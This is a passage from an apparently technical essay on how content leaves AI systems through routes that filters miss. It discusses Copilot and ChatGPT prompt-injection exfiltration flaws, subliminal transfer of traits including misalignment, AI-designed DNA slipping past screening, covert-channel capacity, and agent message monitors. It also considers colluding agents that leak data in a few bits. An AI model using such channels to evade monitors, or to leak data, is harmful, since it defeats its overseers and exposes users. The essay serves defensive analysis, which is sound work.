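Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers. The company said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders can do little to judge the fix. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak as a case study and lists what investigators would need, including documentation of Copilot's defences and a log of the changes Microsoft made. Microsoft later disclosed another Copilot flaw with a very similar description, *CVE-2026-42824*, which it had also already dealt with. The notice doesn't identify the route, so we can't tell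 whether the two flaws were related.

In ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

Microsoft distinguishes defences that make an attack less likely, such as classifiers that look for planted instructions, from those that guarantee a particular attack will fail. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an earlier leak through Markdown images, Microsoft blocked that technique outright. It took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

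Google's Gemini also blocks pictures from outside addresses and removes links that look malicious, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists this as one of five layers of defense, alongside training the model to resist planted instructions. Blocking outside pictures works whatever the address contains, but it also blocks harmless ones.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a system meant to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval, or blocks the request. This keeps more links working than blocking every outside address would, but it fails if the system doesn't recognise the data or if the user approves without reading.

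### Numbers that carry a trait

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, through training or a standing instruction. They asked it to continue sequences of numbers, filtered the results to remove any reference to the trait, and trained a "student" model on the remaining numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often gave the teacher's. The researchers reported similar results for misalignment (a tendency towards harmful behaviour), and with code or written reasoning in place of numbers.

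The student started as a copy of the teacher's base model, and the effect seems to depend on this shared origin. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between different models. It also cites later work in which ordinary language transferred a trait between different models, so a shared base model may matter less when the data are richer than numbers.

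One proposed explanation is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so that making one more likely also makes others with unrelated meanings more likely. Training a student to produce the teacher's numbers could then also make it more likely to name an owl. Entanglements would differ between models, which would explain why number sequences rarely have this effect when the teacher and student are different models.

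Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. For each trait they collected 30,000 answers from the teacher and kept 10,000 that passed the filter. They also trained control students on numbers from a model without the trait. The effects were largest for politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher in about 78%.

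The effect varied considerably by animal, data type and model. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Chess moves transmitted traits more weakly than numbers did. Ministral, one of the three models, showed almost no effect, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

They also expected that limiting the teacher to one-digit numbers would weaken the effect by leaving less room for a signal, but the effect grew stronger for most animals. A narrower format is therefore not always safer, at least when the receiver is a model in training.

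A filter that reads the numbers would find little evidence of the trait. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more powerful classifier might do better. Comparing the student with the control student did reveal the trait, and this comparison is much like the weaker noninterference test.

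The training could also affect refusals. Qwen originally declined to name a favourite politician in 20% to 25% of answers, and students of politician-loving teachers declined less often. A developer who checked only for a new political preference would miss this drop in refusals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) similarly found that a teacher's trait can alter other traits in the student.

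Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is much more fragile than it first appeared. LoRA is a cheap way to train a model further by leaving its original weights alone and learning a small correction to them. For a matrix of original weights $W_0$, the new weights are

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated it can be.

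Nief and colleagues found that traits passed best at intermediate LoRA ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights directly, and they found no effect in Llama 3.1. However, Cloud and colleagues got reliable results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose. The LoRA explanation is therefore based on open models and may not apply to the original results.

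The student's trait also depended on the system prompt. Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on number sequences from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the training system prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to transmit a trait on purpose. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from training could also miss a trait that appears in normal use.

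Plain text can also carry traits from a teacher model to a student. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether a teacher's animal preferences pass to a student through faithful paraphrases, with strict filters on their content. Two of the five preferences passed strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The filters can't rule out small differences in meaning between the paraphrases, so some of the effect may be ordinary learning from their content.

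All these experiments transmitted preferences or tendencies. They give no reason to think that instructions for making a weapon could be transmitted the same way, so subliminal learning is a poor example of an unmonitored channel to a user. It matters most to a developer who trains a new model on an older model's output and relies on a content filter to keep out the older model's faults.

### DNA sequences and the companies that make them

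Almost nobody can judge what a DNA sequence does by reading its letters. Many AI design tools are open source, so no provider filters their output. The main filter comes later, when companies that make DNA screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes this screening as a critical control point.

Most screening software compares a DNA order with known dangerous sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* points out that this can rule out only those sequences and close variants. This was reasonable when new hazards were likely to resemble old ones, but AI tools can now redesign a protein so that the DNA encoding it looks quite different.

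In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening software could detect AI-generated variants of hazardous proteins. They generated more than 75,000 variants and ran the matching sequences through several companies' software, which could not detect them reliably. One tool flagged only about 23%, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

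The researchers spent ten months working with software makers and DNA companies on a patch, which they distributed before publishing. eWeek reports that average detection rose to 72%. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives 97%, but only for variants that were computationally predicted to be more likely to work. The 97% figure is more useful for safety because missing a design that doesn't work does little harm, but it depends on those predictions being right.

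The study measured what the software missed. We don't know how much of that would have been dangerous because, as the immunologist Arturo Casadevall noted in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), nobody made the proteins to check. Actual attempts to order dangerous DNA seem rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer that took part in the study, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years.

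In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched screening tools a harder version of the test, with 5,505 redesigned hazardous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools did well without further changes. A third missed many of the hazardous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of these two did better. The researchers conclude that patched screening software works against widely used design tools. They cite a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggests that the design tools struggle to make a protein that both works and escapes screening.

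This protection depends partly on the design tools' current limits, much as image filters once depended on image generators being unable to produce legible text. If the tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble known ones, software that compares sequences will fail. Wittmann and colleagues want screening that predicts what a sequence does, but no such system is ready for use. They don't yet know whether this is possible for short sequences, for which a company may also have to consider the customer and the rest of the order.

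## How much a channel can carry

After listing the unwatched routes, a provider needs to know how much information each one can carry. Security engineers call this the route's capacity and calculate it using the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

### Mutual information

Shannon measured information by how much uncertainty it removes. If all 1,024 amounts on Lampson's bill are equally likely, for example, reading the bill removes ten bits. When some messages are more likely than others, the average uncertainty about the sender's choice $X$ is its entropy:

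$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

The receiver sees an output $Y$, which noise may have changed on the way. Let $H(X \mid Y)$ be the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once the receiver has seen $Y$. The difference is the mutual information, the amount that got through:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

A channel that makes no errors leaves the receiver with no uncertainty about $X$, so the whole message arrives. If $Y$ is independent of $X$, the receiver learns nothing about the message.

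A sender can often get more through by using some signals more than others, for example by favouring the quick ones. Capacity is the most that any such choice can achieve. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give it per unit of time as

$$C = \max_{P(X)} \frac{I(X;Y)}{E(T)},$$

where $E(T)$ is the average time it takes to send one signal. They also object to the word "bandwidth", which the Orange Book and the 1993 guide use for the same quantity. In communications engineering, bandwidth is the range of frequencies a signal occupies, and capacity depends on it.

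Reaching capacity on a noisy channel requires coding, which adds redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. A spelling alphabet does this on a bad telephone line, where "Bravo" is harder to mishear than "B".

In 1987, Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, applied this theory to a whole computer. The sender is one user, the receiver is another, and whatever everyone else does counts as noise. One of Millen's examples is a machine with a single switch that any user can flip. The sender either flips it or leaves it alone, and the receiver then looks at its position. If the receiver knows what the other users did, each look reveals one bit. If the others are as likely as not to have changed the position, it reveals nothing. In general, if the others leave the position unchanged with probability $q$, the capacity in bits per look is

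$$C = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.9$ this is 0.53, so an error in one look out of ten costs nearly half the capacity.

Millen also proved that noninterference implies zero capacity, provided that the sender acts independently of the other users. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the sender can flip a switch that others also flip at random. The switch fails the noninterference test because the sender affects what the receiver sees, but it carries no information. The noninterference test is stricter because it covers the worst case, in which an attacker knows or controls what the others do.

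### Estimates in practice

Analysts often used a simpler formula, which Gligor gives in the 1993 guide:

$$B = \frac{b}{T_r + T_s + 2T_{cs}}.$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits per transfer, usually one. $T_s$ is the time the sender needs to set the signal, $T_r$ is the time the receiver needs to read it and get ready for the next one, and $T_{cs}$ is the time the computer takes to switch from one program to the other, which it does twice per transfer.

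In one Secure Xenix channel, the sender signals by filling a table of files in use or leaving space in it, and the receiver reads the signal by trying to open a file. On average, setting the signal takes 3.05 milliseconds, reading it takes 12.1, and the two switches between sender and receiver take 6 in total. Each bit therefore takes 21.15 milliseconds, so the channel carries about 47 bits per second. The UNIX directory channel described earlier carries only about half a bit per second, because creating and removing directories is slow.

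A more exact method, also Millen's, counts the different signal sequences a sender could complete in a given time. If $N(t)$ sequences take time $t$, the capacity is the value that $\log_2 N(t)/t$ approaches as $t$ grows. The two methods give nearly the same capacity for the table channel, but the simple formula gives too low a figure when a 0 and a 1 take very different times to send.

Gligor tells analysts to assume favourable conditions for the sender. The estimate assumes the fastest available operations and ignores other programs, which can cut a channel's rate by as much as 75% but may not be running when someone uses the channel. Several channels used side by side can carry roughly the sum of their capacities. The Orange Book didn't require that sum, but Gligor advises considering it when assessing the threat to a particular system. In *Capacity Estimation and Auditability of Network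 Covert Channels*, Venkatraman and Newman-Wolfe estimate that several simple network channels could carry orders of magnitude more than channels inside one machine.

Transient channels deliver a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist. Capacity normally describes a channel that someone can use indefinitely, but Gligor warns that a transient channel can still leak a large volume of data. A single answer from an AI model is much like a transient channel, since it arrives once and ends.

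### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Orange Book's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats a capacity above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leak as fast as an ordinary terminal displayed text.

A channel below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Any machine that handles data at several levels of secrecy has some slow channels deep in its design, and narrowing them can slow the machine for all its users. Under the guideline, the system should also be able to audit, wherever possible, the use of any channel that may exceed one bit every ten seconds, so that an administrator can detect a significant leak and deal with it.

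Gligor found no specific policy behind these numbers and gave two examples in which they would be wrong. In one, a system holds up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, would take more than three minutes to leak one image. In an hour, it would leak less than 0.2% of the collection, and the leak would probably show up in the audit records, so Gligor considered the channel tolerable.

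In the other example, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second is too slow to need auditing under the guideline, but it leaks a key in under eleven minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would expire before all of it had leaked. The tolerable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of five million because the secrets differ in size and lifetime.

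### A page of text in a picture

The same arithmetic works for an image generator. The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose the generator takes 30 seconds to draw a page with 300 legible words, and each word carries ten bits, as if the writer had picked it from 1,024 equally likely words. English has far more words than that, but the context rules most of them out at any given point. The rate is then

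$$\frac{300 \times 10 \text{ bits}}{30 \text{ seconds}} = 100 \text{ bits per second},$$

which is right at the Orange Book's threshold for a high-capacity channel. An older generator that could manage one legible word in the same time would carry a third of a bit per second, which the guideline would accept.

Small gains in accuracy per word can also greatly increase the share of pages with no errors. If the generator draws each word correctly with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance that all 300 words on a page are right is $p^{300}$. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases the share of error-free pages from 5% to 74%. The average number of correct words per page rises only from 297 to 299.7, so a team that tracked average accuracy would hardly notice the improvement.

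### What current generators achieve

We can replace the assumed accuracy with measurements from several 2026 benchmarks. *UltraText Bench* (2026) tests models on generating pictures such as menus, invoices and newspaper pages, and supplies all the text that should appear in them. Its hardest English prompts contain 2,387 characters on average (roughly 400 words), spread over about nine places in the picture. A vision-language model rates each result from 0 to 100, based mostly on whether the text is correct, complete and clear.

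On those prompts, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 37.92, GPT Image 1.5 scored 77.21, and GPT Image 2, the developer version of Images 2.0, scored 99.36. By the judge's scores, dense text in OpenAI's pictures went from mostly wrong to nearly perfect in little more than a year.

Other tests of GPT Image 2 are much less flattering.

| Test | What the model had to draw | Result for GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
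| *UltraText Bench*, hardest English prompts | About 2,400 characters in several places | Rating of 99.36 out of 100 |
| LongText-Bench | Short passages | 96% text accuracy |
| CVTG-2K | Two to five separate pieces of text | About 90% of words correct |
| Hong and Zhou | Passages of 64 to 512 words on a white page | Word error rate of 28% |

The LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K results come from *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which presents a competing model. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) notes that LongText-Bench uses fairly short texts and misses faults in crowded layouts, so it may not represent a full page well, despite its name. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that every system does worse on CVTG-2K as the number of separate texts grows.

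The last row shows the strictest test. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (Hong and Zhou, 2026) asked for images containing exact copies of 500 Wikipedia passages, then read the images with text-recognition software. GPT Image 2 got 4.9% of characters wrong. The error rate for words was higher, at 28.3%, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong.

Part of the disagreement comes from the programs that read the images. *UltraText Bench* warns that its scores are ratings, not percentages of correct characters, and that a vision-language model may silently correct a letter the generator drew wrongly. In one of its examples, a picture with degraded small characters received the full score. Text-recognition software also makes mistakes, though Hong and Zhou repeated the test for five other configurations with a second program and got similar results. The material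 differs too, so we can't say how much of the gap each cause explains.

None of the measured word accuracies reaches the example's 99%. At 96%, a 300-word page would come out flawless about once in 200,000 attempts. But capacity falls much more slowly than the chance of a flawless page. Suppose 28% of the words come out wrong, and a wrong word is equally likely to be any of the other 1,023. The standard formula then gives 6.3 bits per word instead of 10, so the page could still carry about 1,900 of its 3,000 bits with a good error-correcting code. A real reader has one advantage over the receiver in this calculation, because a misdrawn word usually still resembles the right one.

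Test settings also affect the estimate. When Hong and Zhou raised GPT Image 1.5 from low to medium quality, its word error rate fell from 61% to 35%. Gligor's rule is to assume good conditions for the sender, so a provider should measure a generator at the best quality users can choose.

The size of a picture also limits how much text it can carry. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a defence that turns text into pictures before an agent reads it. Its designers settled on 40 lines per picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, because a smaller font made one of their models, GPT-5.4 mini, much worse at reading. At ten words a line, that would be 400 words, or 4,000 bits on the assumption above. People may be able to read smaller text than a filter can, so a provider needs to test its filter on the smallest text that people can read.

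### What a reader can repair

Ordinary prose is redundant. There are nearly twelve million possible five-letter strings, but only a tiny fraction are English words. A random mistake therefore tends to produce a non-word, which the reader notices and corrects from context. For example, a reader can tell that "duogh" in "knead the duogh for ten minutes" should be "dough".

A wrong digit can be hard to notice because any three digits form a valid number. If the generator draws "350 g of water" as "850 g", the sentence still makes sense. An experienced baker would realise that the dough will be far too wet, but a beginner may not. If the error turns 350 into 380, even the experienced baker may miss it. The same goes for dates, part numbers and code.

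Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of content in *IGenBench*. They wrote a prompt containing the full data for each of 600 infographics, gave the prompts to ten image generators, and had a model check the resulting pictures by answering yes-or-no questions about them. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 90% of the checks, but only 49% of its infographics passed all of them. The hardest checks were those that every required data item was present and correct, with a score of 0.21.

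Each infographic had about nine checks. If failures were independent, a generator that passed 90% of checks would get about 40% of infographics entirely right. The actual share was higher, so failures tend to cluster in the same infographics. Errors in drawn words may cluster in the same way, in which case flawless pages are more common than the $p^{300}$ estimate suggests.

Image generators can also write legible text that is wrong. Hong and Zhou gave GPT Image 2 competition-style maths problems and asked it to draw its reasoning and the answer. It got 73% of the answers right, against 93% for GPT-5.2 writing ordinary text, and some pictures from the tested generators showed faulty steps in clear lettering. The gap almost disappeared on school science questions, at 97% against 99%. A generator that works out its own text therefore seems to be nearly as accurate as a text model on simple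 facts, but less accurate on long chains of reasoning. This limit may not hold where a separate reasoning model writes the text first, as it can in ChatGPT's thinking mode.

### When a limit on the rate protects

Slowing a channel works very well against stealing large files. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte, which is eight trillion bits. At 100 bits per second, copying them would take about 2,500 years. At the same rate, the 3,000-bit page from the example would take 30 seconds.

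Anthropic uses this difference in size to protect its weights. In a May 2025 report on the security standard it introduced with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic listed "egress bandwidth controls", or limits on outbound data, among its defences against theft by non-state attackers. Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the controls are meant to prevent anyone from stealing the entire weights. In a statement reproduced by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic says the controls can turn the size of the weights into a security advantage. At that time, Anthropic expected future limits to be low enough to make theft before detection "very difficult", even for an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems.

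A company that serves millions of users can't limit its outbound data to anywhere near 100 bits per second. Suppose its models send users a terabyte of text a day, and the company sets the cap at that level. A thief could take a terabyte of weights in one day, but only by using the whole connection, which would make the service visibly fail. A thief who could take 1% of the traffic unnoticed would need 100 days. The cap protects the weights only if the company detects the theft within those 100 days, so it still needs monitoring.

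None of this helps against a user who asks for forbidden instructions. A provider that slowed its image generator from 30 seconds to five minutes would cut the capacity in the example from 100 to 10 bits per second, but the user would still get the same page, four and a half minutes later.

### Short messages

Moskowitz and Kang had already pointed out that capacity is a poor measure for short secrets. They imagine a channel that carries one bit in the first tick of a clock, takes two ticks for the next bit, then four, then eight. Sending $n$ bits takes $2^n - 1$ ticks, so the long-run rate is

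$$C = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{n}{2^n-1} = 0.$$

The channel has zero capacity, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. A channel that carried 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards would also have zero capacity. Capacity measures the rate a channel can sustain over a very long time, so it is useful for assessing whether a terabyte could be stolen but much less useful for a single page.

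They therefore proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It defines what a system's owner will tolerate by the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to leak, and its fidelity, meaning how much of it arrives intact. They left the values open because these depend on the secret, and suggested tightening them for more sensitive secrets.

A chatbot provider might bar any output form from giving one user more than 1,000 bits of restricted text in a day with at least 80% of it intact. These values are only illustrative. The picture in the example would exceed this limit in a single answer, however long it took to generate.

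Fidelity is the most useful addition for AI outputs, because the provider must then decide when a garbled message stops being dangerous. Prose may still be dangerous after many errors, while a few wrong quantities can ruin a recipe.

### When a few bits are enough

Someone still has to choose the length, and in the earlier case of two capable agents and a bill, a single bit was enough to do harm. Schroeder de Witt accepts the classical upper bound on a leak, the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages, but denies that this bound limits the harm.

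Schroeder de Witt partly accepts the objection that this is just compression, with the agents' shared knowledge acting as a codebook. But it matters which information the compression keeps, and strategic agents would keep whatever does the most harm.

The three exceptions were a sender that isn't strategic, a sender and receiver who lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same fact, and a remaining capacity smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact. The entropy condition is easy to meet when the harm is spread over many bits, so the classical reasoning still works there, but it is very hard to meet when the harmful fact is whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

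This argument concerns agents that leak other people's data to an accomplice, but it also applies to a chatbot answering a user's question. The user has already chosen the fact and named it in the question, so the model doesn't need to be strategic, and the two need no common knowledge beyond a language. The first two conditions therefore give no reassurance here, and the provider has to rely on the answer being too long for the channel.

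Whether the bread recipe is too long for the channel depends on what the user already knows. Let $R$ be the recipe and $K$ the user's knowledge. The user needs only $H(R \mid K)$ bits, the part of the recipe that $K$ leaves uncertain. That may be most of the 3,000 bits for a beginner, but a baker who has forgotten only the oven temperature, and knows it is one of sixteen settings, needs at most four. Restricting answers to a few bits would therefore keep dangerous instructions from a novice much more effectively than from an expert who is missing one detail. Private facts about a person often take only a few bits to convey, even to someone who knows nothing about them.

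In other respects, a user asking questions is easier to guard against than a pair of scheming agents. The user has to type a question, which a prompt check can read, whereas the agents' choice of topic leaves no trace. Extracting a long secret at a few bits per answer would also take hundreds of questions, which would appear in the provider's records. Schroeder de Witt expects growing capability to help leaking agents more than the people watching them, partly because agents can disguise their messages. A model answering a user in legible text isn't disguising anything, so a more capable filter should catch more.

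### Choosing a unit

Bits per second is the right measure of capacity for leaked model weights, and for an agent that might leak data over weeks without anyone noticing. For content that a user requests, delivery speed hardly matters, so bits per response is more informative.

| Unit | Where it works | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second | Large files and long-running leaks | A short message can do the harm |
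| Bits per response | Output forms too small for the content | A long answer may be harmless or wrong |
| Usable restricted content per request | Users who ask for forbidden material | Experts may disagree about what is usable |

Testers can easily estimate bits per response because they can use harmless text. The estimate lets a provider quickly rule out some routes. A date field has room for perhaps 15 bits, enough to pick any day in the last 90 years, so it can't hold instructions. It could still reveal someone's date of birth, so the provider can't rule it out as a route for private data.

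A route can carry many bits without being dangerous, though. A picture of a shopping list and a picture of a forbidden recipe may hold the same amount of text. The danger depends on how much the reader learns about $R$ from the output beyond what $K$ already covers, and whether the reader can act on it. Nobody can calculate that in bits for a real set of instructions, so people have to grade it.

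With the bread recipe, the grader could count how many steps and quantities a second person recovers correctly. One picture might have 95% of its words right but give the wrong amounts of flour and water, while another has 80% of its words right and every quantity correct. The first picture would score higher on text accuracy and carry more bits, but a reader would make better bread from the second. For restricted instructions, a provider should therefore treat the second as the larger leak.

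## Closing, narrowing and watching a channel

Once a provider knows which channels are open and how much each can carry, it can choose among the three responses Gligor describes for a known covert channel: eliminate it, limit its capacity, or record its use so that anyone who exploits it risks getting caught. Under the Orange Book's guideline, designers combine these responses by eliminating the faster channels where they can, narrowing those that remain, and auditing any that are still fast enough to matter.

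An AI provider can likewise close, narrow or watch a channel. Some of these options work only against hidden data, not against an answer that the user can read but no filter can.

### Closing a route

To eliminate a channel in an operating system, the designer usually has to stop programs from sharing something, such as the memory area in the earlier example. For channels that work through shared hardware, the designer can allow only programs with the same security level to run at the same time. In the worst case, this leaves all but one processor idle.

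The simplest way to close a channel in an AI product is to withhold the feature that creates it. OpenAI's voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, could not run code when they launched in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), that restriction and the models' limited access to tools greatly constrained the cybersecurity risk. The company planned to reassess its safeguards before adding more tools.

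Withholding a feature closes a route only if users can't reach the same feature another way. GPT-Live can pass harder tasks to a more capable model, so OpenAI also relies on that model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) notes that the new voice mode launched without video and screen sharing, which users could still find in the older modes. OpenAI didn't present the omission as a safety measure, but if it had been one, the older modes would have left the route open.

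Canonicalisation keeps the feature but rewrites its output into one standard form. For example, a program can delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and put the fields of every JSON record in the same order. A receiver then learns nothing from those details. The short parser that converted agents' commands back to JSON did something similar, although its purpose was to give a guard familiar input.

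Canonicalisation does little harm when the details it deletes have no legitimate use, but some do. Persian spelling, for instance, uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) therefore recommends testing such rules on multilingual text before deployment. Canonicalisation also has no effect on legible content, so a bread recipe put into standard form still gives the same instructions.

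### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

A developer can also remove restricted material from the training data. If the model never learns the material, it can't write it, draw it, speak it or put it in a tool call. Data filtering is therefore the only response here that also covers output forms nobody has listed.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text on biology that could help someone cause harm. The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

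In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens damaged other knowledge less than removing whole documents did. Token filtering also worked better on larger models. On medical text, their largest filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

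Both results come from models far smaller than current frontier models. A more capable model might work out some of the missing material from the general science it still knows, and neither experiment rules this out. The developer also has to decide before training what to remove, and that choice affects legitimate users too. For example, a model that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens is less useful to someone developing a vaccine.

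Filtering the training data doesn't block material that reaches the model later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the conversation, for example through a search tool. An image generator that can search the web therefore still needs a filter on what passes from the search to the picture. An agent that reads a company's email also receives private data after training, so the provider can't protect that data by changing what the model learned.

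### Turning speech into text

If a provider keeps both the feature and the knowledge, it needs a filter that can read the output. One approach is to convert the output into text and reuse an existing text filter. This became harder with OpenAI's voice products as the models improved.

The original ChatGPT Voice used three models. The first turned the user's speech into text, the second wrote an answer, and the third read the answer aloud. A text filter could check the answer before the user heard it. Advanced Voice Mode replaced all three with a single model that took in and produced audio. This made conversations smoother, but the system no longer wrote out an answer that a filter could check first.

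According to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*, OpenAI ran its text moderation classifier on transcripts of both sides of GPT-4o conversations and blocked the output if the classifier detected potentially harmful language.

A transcript of spoken instructions keeps nearly everything that matters, apart from misheard words and numbers. But transcripts lose the speaker's tone, accent and identity. OpenAI had listed unauthorised voice generation among GPT-4o's risks, and a sentence in an imitated voice produces the same transcript as one in a standard voice. Testers of GPT-Live also looked at impersonation and at voices that sound like a child's, neither of which a transcript would show. OpenAI deals with imitation partly by limiting ChatGPT to nine predefined voices, which closes most of that route instead of filtering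 it.

GPT-Live adds a timing problem because it can listen and speak at once. OpenAI checks what both sides say during the conversation. If the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken warning or end the conversation. OpenAI doesn't say whether these checks use the audio, a transcript or both.

A provider can hold back a picture until a filter has finished, but holding back speech creates a pause. If the model speaks 150 words a minute and the check runs four seconds behind, the user will hear about ten words before the system can interrupt. That is a small part of a 300-word recipe, but it's enough to reveal a person's name and diagnosis. A late check therefore limits how much the channel can carry but doesn't close it.

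The published tests provide little evidence of how well these checks work. OpenAI gave the models real recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and synthetic speech written to cover rare cases, then graded the responses. Separately, testers tried to provoke bad behaviour with the system's other safeguards turned off. Both tests help assess the models' training, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for how much unsafe speech the live checks catch. GPT-Live can also display visual cards while it talks, so a filter on the speech alone would cover only part of the answer. OpenAI has since added a system card for an updated version, GPT-Live-1.1.

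The alternative to conversion is a model that judges the output in its original form, as OpenAI's monitor does for pictures. Such a model can consider tone of voice or the layout of a diagram. However, it needs more computation, and its developer has to collect examples and measure errors separately for each form. A text filter comes with years of examples and testing, and human reviewers can read a transcript much faster than they can listen to a recording.

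Conversion also introduces errors. If the transcription software gets a word wrong, the text filter cannot detect the mistake. I expect a good transcript to be enough for spoken recipes, but imitated voices and diagrams need a model that can process the original audio or image.

### Narrowing a channel

When a designer can't remove a channel, Gligor recommends reducing its capacity by adding noise or delay. For example, many operating systems gave each new program the next number in a sequence. One program could tell from a gap in the numbers whether another had launched a program, and could receive between 10 and 500 bits per second this way. Assigning the numbers at random reduced the rate to almost nothing and hardly slowed the machine.

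A well-placed delay can also slow a channel with little loss of performance for ordinary users. In some channels, the sender signals by filling up a shared resource, so that the receiver gets an error. Ordinary users rarely get this error, so a delay that applies only after it rarely affects them.

Metere applies these ideas to messages sent by AI agents. Every outgoing text message has to pass through a reference monitor, which uses ten techniques. The table lists nine of them in order, with two alternative ways of rewriting text combined in one row.

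| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| Canonicaliser | Puts the text into a standard form |
| Taint tracker | Blocks passwords, keys and data marked as sensitive |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how much hidden data the message could hold |
| Replay sentinel | Flags repeated messages with only cosmetic changes |
| Noise injector | Standardises spacing and repeated punctuation |
| Rewriter | Replaces the sender's wording, using fixed rules or a language model |
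| Timing scrambler | Adds a random delay |
| Behavioural limits | Restrict the number, size and timing of messages |

The tenth technique, which is off by default, sends dummy messages so that an observer can't learn much from when real ones appear.

The canonicaliser runs first so that the other stages receive standard text. The scanner runs before the rewriter because it estimates what the sender's own wording could have carried. Decisions about timing come last, after the content is final.

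Each stage can pass a message, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. If a stage that is enforcing its decisions crashes, the monitor cancels the message. The language-model rewriter is an exception, because the message continues without its rewriting when its model is unavailable.

The monitor also keeps a capacity ledger for each destination, which tracks an allowance measured in bits. Suppose the allowance holds up to 600 bits and refills at one bit per second. A message with 100 characters of encoded data could carry up to 600 bits, because each character can hold six. Sending it would use up the allowance, and another message like it would have to wait ten minutes. The scanner is designed to overestimate, so it also counts harmless attachments and random ID numbers against the allowance.

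### Signed pictures and sound

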